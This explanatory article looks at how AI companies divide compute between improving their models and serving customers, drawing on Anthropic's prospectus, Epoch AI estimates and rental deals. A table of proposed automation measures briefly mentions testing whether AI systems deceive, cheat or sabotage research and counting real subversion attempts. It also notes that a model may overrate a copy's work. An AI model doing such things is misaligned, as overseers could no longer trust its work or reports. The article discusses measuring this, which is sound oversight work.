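# How a company divides its AI labour between improving AI and other work

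## What is being divided, and why the choice is hard

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) owns or rents a large stock of specialised chips, but usually not enough for everything it wants to do. It can use them to run its AI systems for paying customers or for its own daily business, or to make its next AI systems better. Improvement earns nothing this year but may make every later hour of AI work more productive. The company's product will fall behind if it uses too few chips for improvement, but if it uses too many, it turns customers away today and may never earn the money back.

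Engineers call the processing capacity of the chips compute, and they measure it in dollars, chips or the operations the chips can perform. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had access to compute equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2025.

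A company uses compute for training and inference. In training, chips process a great deal of data and adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to do work. Serving is inference for customers. AI labour is the work that running copies of AI models do for customers, for the company's operations or for research, so all AI labour is inference. Training runs also use compute, often for weeks, but involve no AI labour. A company that counted only its AI labour would therefore miss part of the compute it uses for research. Strictly, the company divides its compute, and AI labour is one of the things that compute produces.

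The uses that compete for the chips are these:

- Serving customers, from single questions to a chatbot up to long tasks that a business hands over whole.
- The company's own operations, such as writing code and repairing faults. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, gives an example from its own staff's use of Claude, the family of models it sells. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years.
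- AI agents doing research. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running code and acting on the results.
- Experiments, which are trial runs that test a research idea, often on a small model. The compute they take is experiment compute.
- Training runs for models that the company means to release. These sound like the main expense, but Epoch AI found that they took only a small share of research compute spending at the three companies it compared.
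- Chip design. OpenAI plans to start running its models on chips of its own in 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, and AI agents can do some of the work of optimising a chip.
- Safety work, meaning tests of what a model might do wrong and research into how people can supervise it.

Some work fits several of these headings. One Anthropic project was both safety work and agent research, and it consisted largely of experiments. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000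 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Company accounts make these categories even harder to separate. Anthropic books its internal use of Claude together with research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI combined OpenAI's research and training because it could not tell how the company separates them. Comparing published splits therefore requires some care, as with serving's share of Anthropic's compute bill (less than a third in the first half of 2026) and inference's share of OpenAI's compute (about half in 2025).

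### How AI labour differs from staff

A company can run twice as many copies of an AI model if it has the chips, without the recruiting and training it would need to double its engineers. On this basis, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

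The number of copies is a doubtful measure of AI labour, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model in April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. On a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen a strong next step, the models won only about 20% of the time. Running many more copies would presumably not change that second figure much.

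A company can also reassign AI labour quickly, using the same chips to answer customers one week and run research agents the next. Mint reports that Anthropic told investors it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool", with software that sends each piece of work to the chips where it is most productive. But training is harder than inference to move from one type of chip to another. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 chips, reportedly suited training badly because it mixes several types. Tom's Hardware, in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, suggests that this was a key reason its owner leased it to Anthropic, which wanted it mainly for serving customers. Contracts can also limit how a company uses chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude from their own data centres, and Epoch AI points out that a developer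 may not have enough control over such chips to use them for research. It roughly estimates that they made up a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

A better model improves every copy at once, which no training course does for a human workforce. Of the differences between AI and human labour, this one matters most for how a company divides its AI labour. Anthropic said that when it replaced Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the cost of a task fell by about 40% and its margins held. If so, the same chips could do about two-thirds more tasks.

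This makes research an unusual investment, because its return depends on how much other work the improved AI goes on to do. A discovery that raises the output of every chip by a tenth adds 100 units of output a year for a company with 1,000 units of compute on other work, but only ten for a company with 100, even though both may have needed the same amount of research to make it.

### The choice in symbols, and an example

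Three quantities are enough to state the problem. K is the company's total compute. The research share, s, is the fraction of K that goes to improving its AI systems, so that 1 − s is left for everything else. Efficiency, A, is the useful work that the company gets from one unit of compute. Output from other work in a year is then

(1 − s) × A × K

Raising s lowers the first factor immediately and raises A later. Managers can do little about K in the short run. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and in November 2026 it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It can add short-term capacity, but at a higher price per unit. Because past decisions mostly determine this year's K, the remaining choice is s.

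The same letters have other meanings in the economics literature. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses A for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a model needs to reach a given capability, and K for inference compute alone. Algorithmic efficiency is one source of the broader A used here. Others include software that serves customers with fewer chips and models that get a task right at the first attempt.

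To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute, and each unit does one unit of work a year. If it puts them all into other work, it gets 1,000 units of work every year. Now suppose it puts 300 units into research instead, and this raises efficiency by 50% a year.

| Year | Efficiency (A) with research | Other work, s = 0 | Other work, s = 0.3 | Running total, s = 0 | Running total, s = 0.3 |
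|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1,000 | 1,575 | 3,000 | 3,325 |

In the second year, the company that does research gets more other work done than the company that doesn't, but it still has to make up the first year's shortfall. Its running total exceeds the other company's only about five months into the third year. Until then, anyone judging by income to date would conclude that the research had been a waste.

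Economists would measure the cost of the research by its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that the company gave up, which in the first year is 300 units of other work. This excludes the rent on the chips, because the company owes the rent either way. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, for instance, set minimum payments that fall due whether or not it uses the capacity. The opportunity cost depends on whether customers are waiting for capacity, as they were in 2026. Anthropic had planned for roughly tenfold growth but was on course for eightyfold, and its users complained of usage limits and outages, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* (2026). Moving a chip to research at such a time loses the company a sale, while in a month with idle chips it costs little more than the electricity.

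The second idea that the decision needs is the marginal return, which is what one more unit of compute adds in a given use. It can be far from the average. Suppose that 200 of the 300 research units would have raised efficiency by 43% a year on their own, and that the last 100 added just seven points. Research as a whole still looks splendid. Yet a company that stopped at 200 would do 800, 1,144 and 1,636 units of other work, a three-year total of 3,580 against 3,325. Over three years the last 100 units were a mistake, and the good average hid it. (Over six years they would have paid, because the small difference in growth compounds.)

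Elasticity expresses the same kind of relation in percentages. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Going from 200 to 300 research units, a 50% increase, lifts the yearly gain from 43% to 50%, an increase of about 16%, so the elasticity is roughly one third. Elasticity has no units, so estimates from different companies can at least be compared.

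### What the example takes for granted

Research comes out ahead in this calculation only under certain assumptions, all open to doubt. One is that each unit of other work is worth as much as the last, so customers who bought 1,000 units will buy 1,575 at the same price.

The result also depends on the 50% gain. With a gain of 20% a year, the running total would not overtake until the fifth year. The gain may also change as research goes on. It could shrink as good ideas become harder to find, or because of a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits output however much the others grow. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers using Claude now produce code faster than people can review it. Compute for experiments could be a harder bottleneck to remove if AI agents need large experiments as much as human researchers do. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence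 Explosion?* (2025) gives a baseline estimate that research labour can substitute for compute quite well, but warns that compute may still be a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments at the largest scale. The gain could also grow, since better AI does better research. In the strong case, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress speeds up without any growth in people, compute or other outside inputs.

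They also warn that AI systems might become much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can easily check the answer, but hardly better at the broader work that customers pay for. Research efficiency would then rise by 50% a year while the A in the formula stayed nearly flat.

The example also holds K fixed, although income from customers pays for more chips, and work on chip design may make each chip cheaper or faster. And it treats a unit of work in the third year as equal to one today, whereas investors mark down future income for waiting, for risk and for the chance that a rival takes it. The yearly rate of that markdown is the effective discount rate. At about 47% a year, the example's three-year gain from research disappears.

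Rivals complicate the calculation in another way, because they can learn from some of a leading company's work. Epoch AI reasons that companies behind the frontier can see what worked for the leaders and skip much of the costly experimentation. Safety concerns can also delay the return. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. In the example, if the first efficiency gain came a year late while the 300 units stayed in research, the running total would not move ahead until the end of the fourth year, when it would lead by 25 units.

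## Counting where the compute goes now

A company has to know how much compute each use takes before it can decide whether to move compute from one use to another. Its managers can find this out from the software that assigns jobs to chips. Outsiders have to work from financial statements, which accountants prepare for other purposes.

### Building the account

The simplest unit is the chip-hour, one chip reserved for one hour. A company with 10,000 identical chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and each belongs in a category in the account, including idle hours. A company with several types of chip can weight them by speed, as Epoch AI does when it converts chips to H100 equivalents.

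Staff then label each job by its purpose as well as its type of computation, because an agent writing code for a customer and an agent writing code for the next training run both use inference. The categories are the uses described in the previous section: paid serving, free serving, the company's own operations, research agents, experiments, training runs and idle time. Safety work and chip design are better recorded with a second label, since both consist largely of agents and experiments that these categories already count.

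The lines must add up to the total compute capacity the company owns or rents. The research share, s, is the compute used for research agents, experiments and training runs, divided by that total. Dollars go in a separate column, for reasons that are clear from Anthropic's accounts.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, before its first public sale of shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) called it the clearest view yet of how companies pay for the most advanced AI models. Anthropic divides its main costs into cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing, and all three include compute. Tom's Hardware separated out the compute costs as follows, estimating some of the figures.

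| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Heading in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | at most $1.02bn | at most $2.38bn | Cost of revenue |
| Free access to Claude (estimate) | at most $0.12bn | at most $0.64bn | Sales and marketing |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | at least $1.20bn | at least $5.93bn | Research and development |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | All three |

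The third line is the total minus the first two. The cost of revenue presumably includes some expenses other than compute, so at most $2.38 billion went to serving. Because the first two lines are the largest possible amounts for serving and free access, the third is the smallest possible amount for everything else.

Serving therefore took at most 27% of the bill, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Anthropic did not serve less. Its spending on serving grew 2.3-fold, while the third line grew almost fivefold. Nor had it run out of customers. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split, but a company that spends two-thirds of its compute bill on research and internal use while customers wait evidently expects a lot from that research. (Some of those chips may have been unsuitable for serving, or not free to move.)

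A week later, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). That puts the third quarter at about $9.9 billion, more than the first half. Rijo points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that the interim statements are unaudited.

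The 27% shouldn't be applied to the third quarter, because about half of that quarter's compute bill, $5.0 billion, went on capacity that Anthropic rented under short-term commitments. Anthropic uses such rentals when demand exceeds the capacity it bought in advance. Even if the rented chips served only customers, they may have freed other chips for research, because Anthropic runs all its chips as one pool. Dividing the $5.0 billion between the two uses would require knowing what Anthropic would have cut without the extra capacity.

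### Errors that change the shares

Anthropic counts its internal use of Claude as research, which makes research look larger than it is. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Some of that code trains new models, but some presumably runs systems such as billing, which doesn't improve Claude. How much of the $5.93 billion went to operations is unknown, but if it were a tenth, the research share would be about 60% instead of 66%.

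Free use is a similar case. An accountant can reasonably treat it as marketing, because its purpose is to win paying customers. But the chips do the same work for free and paying users, so a breakdown of chip use should count both as serving. Adding the two lines raises the upper limit on Anthropic's serving share to 34% in the first half of 2026 and 49% a year earlier. The limit still declines over the year, but both figures are noticeably higher than before the correction.

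Dollars can also be a poor measure of computing. Suppose a company has 50 units of compute at $1 each under an old contract and 50 at $2 each under a new one, for a total bill of $150, and uses half the units to serve customers. Customers' work then takes 50% of the compute, but it accounts for 33% of the bill if it runs on the cheap units and 67% if it runs on the expensive ones. The company can therefore change the share it publishes by moving customers' work between the two sets of chips, without changing how much compute that work uses.

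Anthropic's third quarter raises this problem on a large scale, because the company paid a premium for short-term compute. The amended filing describes the premium only as significant, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If the premium were 100%, the $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute would have bought only what $2.5 billion buys under the longer contracts, and the quarter's $9.9 billion would represent about $7.4 billion of compute at those contracts' prices. The premium would also explain why revenue per dollar of compute fell from the previous quarter. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* attributes that fall to the short-term purchases.

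Growth also depends on which physical unit is used. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled during 2025 in electrical power, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it grew about 4.5-fold in H100 equivalents. The two figures differ because the newer chips did more computation per watt. Comparisons between periods therefore need to use the same unit throughout.

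Capacity that cloud companies run is the hardest to classify. Sales of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Hindustan Times, the three companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. If a partner supplies the chips for some of this work and recovers the cost through its fee, Anthropic's accounts would show that cost as a selling expense rather than as compute. Serving and total compute would then both look smaller than they are.

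The opposite error is to count a chip twice. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the same chip can appear in both the owner's total and the user's. A workable rule is to assign each chip to the company that decides what runs on it.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute spending from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors in September 2024. According to these reports, that year's spending was $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was "amortized" over several years, meaning that it was only one year's share of a larger purchase. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which would mean that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Research and training would then make up $5 billion, or 74%, of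 the total compute spending.

The assumption about spreading has a modest effect. Research and training would be 69% of the total with no spreading and 77% with spreading over three years. A bigger concern is that the documents included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and found them plausible, since spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of around 50%. The inference figure presumably excludes the OpenAI models that Microsoft licenses and runs for its own products. That exclusion is right for an account of OpenAI's compute, but the figure would understate how much OpenAI's models are used overall.

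By 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited costs for 2025 were $34 billion and that close to half went to Microsoft, citing journalism that the *Financial Times* verified. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies that the 2025 budget was around $17 billion. That is close to the amount paid to Microsoft, although some of those payments may not have been for compute. On this basis, OpenAI's research and training compute rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion even as its share fell from three-quarters to a half.

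Epoch AI also made an early estimate for Anthropic, which can be checked against the prospectus. It took a reported $4.1 billion for training models in 2025 and calculated the cost of inference from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60%, or $2.7 billion. The total is $6.8 billion. The prospectus gives $7.3 billion for the year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI's estimate from press reports was only about 7% too low, which is some reason to trust the same method for OpenAI. However, the match is little evidence of how the total splits between training and inference.

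Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Inference or serving | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93bn, with internal use | at most $2.38bn | at most 27% |
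| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 5% |

A developer needs a lot of research compute before it has a model worth selling, while serving grows with its customers. That probably explains why Z.ai, with revenue of just $27 million in its half-year, spent 5% on serving. It doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic moved in opposite directions. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and a chip shortage limited Anthropic's serving in 2026. Definitions may also account for part of the difference, because a figure for inference can include free use that Anthropic's cost of revenue leaves out. The table doesn't support the idea that AI companies tend towards a normal split.

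Google's and Meta's AI compute is even harder to estimate, because their chips also run search, advertising and other products, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. Epoch AI's middle estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, was the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range from 1.01 million to 2.55 million. For Meta Superintelligence Labs it was just under 1 million, with a range from 0.61 million to 1.64 million. The top of each range is more than two and a half times the bottom, whereas for SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, it is less than 1.3 times. These totals combine research, training and inference, so an estimate of how much either laboratory uses for research depends on both an uncertain total and a further estimate of how that total is divided.

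A company like Google has to decide which work counts as improving AI. The model that ranks its search results is an AI system, and research that improves the model benefits the company's main business. A manager at Google might reasonably count that research as improving AI. Someone comparing Google with Anthropic should leave it out, along with the chips that run the model.

### Counting the AI labour

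Even a perfect account of compute would not show how much work the AI did, because a chip-hour of inference may produce a finished experiment or a long wrong answer.

The share of code that Claude writes is the easiest figure to obtain and among the least useful, because of the bottleneck in code review. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The law says how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it speeds up. If the part takes a fraction p of the original time and becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

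1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then goes about 1.56 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would go only about 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. A company like this could hand nearly all of its coding to AI without doubling the speed of its research.

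Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is meant to cover the rest of the work. The index grades AI research and development by how much of it Claude does. At the "leads" level, Claude does the work and people supervise. Anthropic placed 26% of its August work at that level, up from under 1% in February.

The 26% is a share of work, not a share of compute or a gain in speed. A small experiment that Claude leads may need a few chips for a day, while a training run under human direction occupies thousands for weeks. Even if the 26% measured time and all of that work became instantaneous, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

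The share may not mean that Claude took over work from people. If researchers used to do 100 tasks and Claude now leads 26 of them, the share is 26% and the company has freed some of its researchers' time. But the share is also about 26% if people still do all 100 and Claude leads 35 extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. The company then has more results, perhaps minor ones.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model may overrate work by a copy of itself, for example by accepting a confident summary as evidence that the agent had been in charge. If the company also changed the rating model between February and August, part of the rise could come from that change. Both problems are fairly easy to address. Researchers could grade a random sample without seeing the model's grades, and they could use one fixed model to rate the old and new months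 together. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, so the rise from under 1% is better evidence than the 26% itself.

The accuracy of such measures has consequences for the company. Rijo reports that the amended prospectus warns that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents, or between five and six for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, needs even more care. How much labour it represents depends on how long the agents run. They would supply about 5 million agent-hours a week if they worked around the clock, but only 420,000 if each ran for two hours a day. The figure also depends on what counts as an agent, since one agent working on a task can start twenty others to search files for a few minutes. For dividing compute, the chip-hours that all the agents use are a sounder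 measure, and the number of tasks they finish to an acceptable standard is better still.

### Measures that companies could adopt

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and of the consequences. It focuses mainly on whether people can still oversee the research, that is, understand and correct it. Several of the measures would also improve the count of where compute goes.

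| Measure | What the company or its testers would record |
|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing an idea to test |
| 2. Comparison trials | Results on the same tasks from people, AI systems and mixed teams |
| 3. Oversight tests | How often checks catch an AI system under instructions to sabotage research |
| 4. Misalignment tests | How readily AI systems deceive, sabotage or cheat |
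| 5. Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score |
| 6. Staff surveys | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | The part AI plays in choosing what to research, train or release |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours on each activity, from time-tracking software |
| 9. Defect reviews | The share of AI output that proves faulty, by level of human checking |
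| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research |
| 11. Researchers | Their number, seniority and spread of performance |
| 12. Compute distribution | The compute that goes to each research activity |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all research spending |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI systems may do, and with how much human approval |

Compute distribution is the research part of the account at the start of this section. Chan and colleagues expect automation to move compute towards internal inference as agents take over work from people. They consider compute distribution, headcount and capital share relatively straightforward for a company to measure, though companies still need systems to classify their compute use. They suggest that governments collect the compute figures confidentially and that outside researchers estimate them from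 public sources, as Epoch AI does.

The capital share is easy to estimate roughly. Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax are $142 million for research compute and $48 million for staff, so compute was about 75% of the two combined. For Z.ai it was about 72%. The real capital shares may be higher, because not all of the staff did research. These shares provide almost no information about automation, because a company that buys a bigger training run raises its capital share without giving any researcher's work to AI. Only the compute distribution would distinguish this from automation.

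Headcount can mislead in the other direction, because a growing company can automate and hire at the same time. Chan and colleagues suggest that a falling number of researchers would indicate automation. But Anthropic's total staff grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, Financial Express reports, even though Claude was by then writing nearly all of the company's code. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together.

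Compute efficiency would be the most useful addition for deciding how to divide compute, if companies reported it for inference as well as training, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Reducing the compute that a task needs directly raises A. Defect reviews would then show whether the extra work was of good quality. If agents produced twice as much code from the same chips but the share fit for use fell from 90% to 60%, usable output would rise by only a third.

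## Estimating what other work is worth

For most AI companies, the best alternative to research is serving customers, so an estimate of what research costs starts with what the same chips would earn from customers. But a company could also use the chips for its own internal work, use them to run a new business, or rent them out. If one of these would bring in more than serving customers, the cost of research is the amount that use would bring in.

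### Revenue per compute dollar

The easiest figure to find is revenue per compute dollar, a company's revenue divided by its total spending on compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic links the rise to buying capacity far in advance. Its compute costs followed the earlier plan while demand far exceeded it, so each dollar of compute brought in more revenue.

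A chip that serves customers earns much more than this average, which also counts research compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion, or $1.82 for each dollar of its $8.95 billion compute bill. At most $2.38 billion of that bill went to serving paying customers, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in at least $6.84, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing.

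This is still an average over everything the company sold. Quarter-to-quarter changes are a little closer to a marginal figure. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives revenue for the first quarter, and Financial Express gives it for the next two. The first two compute figures below follow from the half-year bill and the $2.08.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per compute dollar | Added revenue per added compute dollar |
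|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | $1.40 | |
| Second | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | $2.08 | $3.15 |
| Third | $16.96bn | $9.9bn | $1.71 | $1.24 |

A manager who had used the $2.08 figure in June to forecast revenue from the summer's new compute would have overestimated it by about two-thirds.

The $1.24 isn't the marginal return on serving either. Some of the added compute went to research, and much of it was expensive short-term capacity, so the figure may understate what an extra chip earns from customers. But revenue might have grown without new chips, as customers moved to better-paid work or Anthropic ran its models more efficiently. The published accounts don't allow anyone to separate these effects.

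### Queues, limits and prices

A company can do better with its own records of demand. If customers are waiting at the current price, one more unit of compute sells at that price. Its marginal return is the price less the costs that come with the sale, such as a partner's fee. Once the queue has gone, the company must lower its price to sell more, and existing customers pay the lower price too. The revenue from one more unit is then

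p × (1 − 1/e)

where p is the price and e is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is 2, the last unit adds half its price. If e is 1, it adds nothing.

So it matters a lot whether there is a queue. Microsoft came close to testing this. In the spring of 2026, its engineers got more work out of existing chips, which gave its cloud business, Azure, unplanned capacity. In July Microsoft told investors that this capacity was "quickly monetized".

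Usage limits are harder to interpret. Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding product, Claude Code, when it gained capacity from SpaceX in May, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so the extra use may have brought in no money at first. The return came from keeping subscribers who would have left or attracting new ones, and some users had already been moving to OpenAI's Codex.

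Charging by use makes the value of an extra job easier to see, because each job is presumably worth at least its price to the customer. Microsoft began charging this way for GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, in June. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that customers more than doubled the credits they spent on GitHub's agent features in the following quarter.

Counting refused requests can exaggerate unmet demand, because a customer may ask several suppliers for the same capacity or ask one supplier repeatedly. A company can check for this by offering some waiting customers capacity at a higher price and counting how many accept.

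The value of a chip also changes during the day. Anthropic used to tighten its usage limits at peak hours, which suggests that it had more spare capacity at other times. Even a company that turns customers away every afternoon loses few sales by running an experiment at night, if the experiment can stop and restart.

### The company's own work, and other industries

AI labour that a company uses itself has no price. Its value is the benefit of having the work done or the cost of getting it done another way, whichever is smaller. The wages of the people who would otherwise have done the work are the right measure only if the company would have paid them. Anthropic, for example, probably would not have hired an engineer for four years to make the 800 fixes that Claude made in April.

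Revenue per employee isn't a reliable measure of what AI's work inside a company is worth. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year. Claude's work inside the company may have helped, but the figure would also have risen if the same staff had sold the output of more chips. A more useful test is to charge each department what waiting customers would pay for the compute it uses. If a team then gives some of its compute back, it evidently thought the work done with that compute was worth less than the price.

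A company could also enter other industries and sell finished products, such as audits or new drugs, instead of selling AI labour to the firms that make them. The return per unit of compute is then the new business's revenue minus its non-compute costs, divided by the compute it uses.

Suppose an AI company earns $10 per unit from serving and opens an accountancy firm that uses 100 units. The firm takes in $5,000 and spends $3,500 on staff, licences, insurance and sales, so it earns $15 per unit. But rival accountants who used to buy $800 of AI labour from the company may now go elsewhere. If other customers are waiting, the company can sell them that capacity and lose little. Otherwise, the firm's return drops to $7 per unit, which is less than the company would have earned from serving.

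Microsoft has chosen something in between. In July it launched Microsoft Frontier Co., which will place 6,000 engineers and industry experts with its customers. A trial covered more than 330 projects, including an agent that helps the drug company Novo Nordisk analyse clinical data. Microsoft gets paid for work inside the drug industry without developing drugs, but the 6,000 people are a large cost on top of the chips. Even if automating ordinary work is worth more to the economy than automating research, a company gains only the part of that value it can charge for.

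### What SpaceX's rent implies

Rent is easier to estimate because chips have a market rental price. That price rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a company could rent out its chips but uses them for research, the research costs at least the rent it gives up, minus what it would have spent on serving the customer.

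SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, does both. In a passage of its prospectus that Willison (2026) published, it said that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting Anthropic capacity at Colossus and Colossus II for $1.25 billion a month. The rented capacity came to about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. That is about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.30 an hour. (Some of the chips are newer than the H100, so this isn't directly comparable with an H100's rent.)

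SpaceX must have expected to get less than the $5.30 an hour rent from using these chips itself, after allowing for costs, or it would have kept them, and Anthropic must have expected to get more. The rent is therefore an upper limit on the chips' value to SpaceX and a lower limit on their value to Anthropic, but we can't tell from it how far either value was from $5.30.

Colossus 1 was probably worth much less to SpaceX than the rent. Its mixture of chips made it awkward for training, and *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that SpaceX also had trouble with delays in the connection to its other data centres. SpaceX kept other chips to train Grok 5. If a tenant would have paid a similar rent for those, SpaceX presumably thought the training was worth at least as much as the rent it gave up. A company can sensibly rent out some chips and keep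 others, because they may not be equally useful for research and because research gains less from each additional chip.

For Anthropic, the rent may be close to the cost of its last unit of compute. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5.03 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter. If these are the same payments, SpaceX supplied most or all of that capacity. Epoch AI thought that Anthropic might be paying a large premium, which could have been worthwhile. If SpaceX's compute cost twice the usual price, Anthropic's earnings per dollar of serving compute would fall from $5.50 to $2.75, provided that the compute served customers who were waiting.

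The price is less informative about later years. The contract was to run until May 2029, but after the first three months either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that his company had asked for the short commitment. SpaceX may have wanted the chips back for Grok or expected rents to rise. By October the two companies had agreed on about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, presumably for more chips, and had postponed the earliest date for giving notice to January 2027.

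SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to others if Anthropic left. In late June, Reflection AI, another developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). This is some evidence for SpaceX's claim, but the payment is only an eighth of what Anthropic was paying, so it isn't much of a test of whether SpaceX could replace Anthropic at the same price.

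### How Microsoft ranks its uses

Microsoft rents chips to Azure customers and also needs them for its own products, mainly the AI assistants it sells as Copilot. In January 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the Copilot products for office work and coding get chips first, then research and product development, and that Azure gets the remainder.

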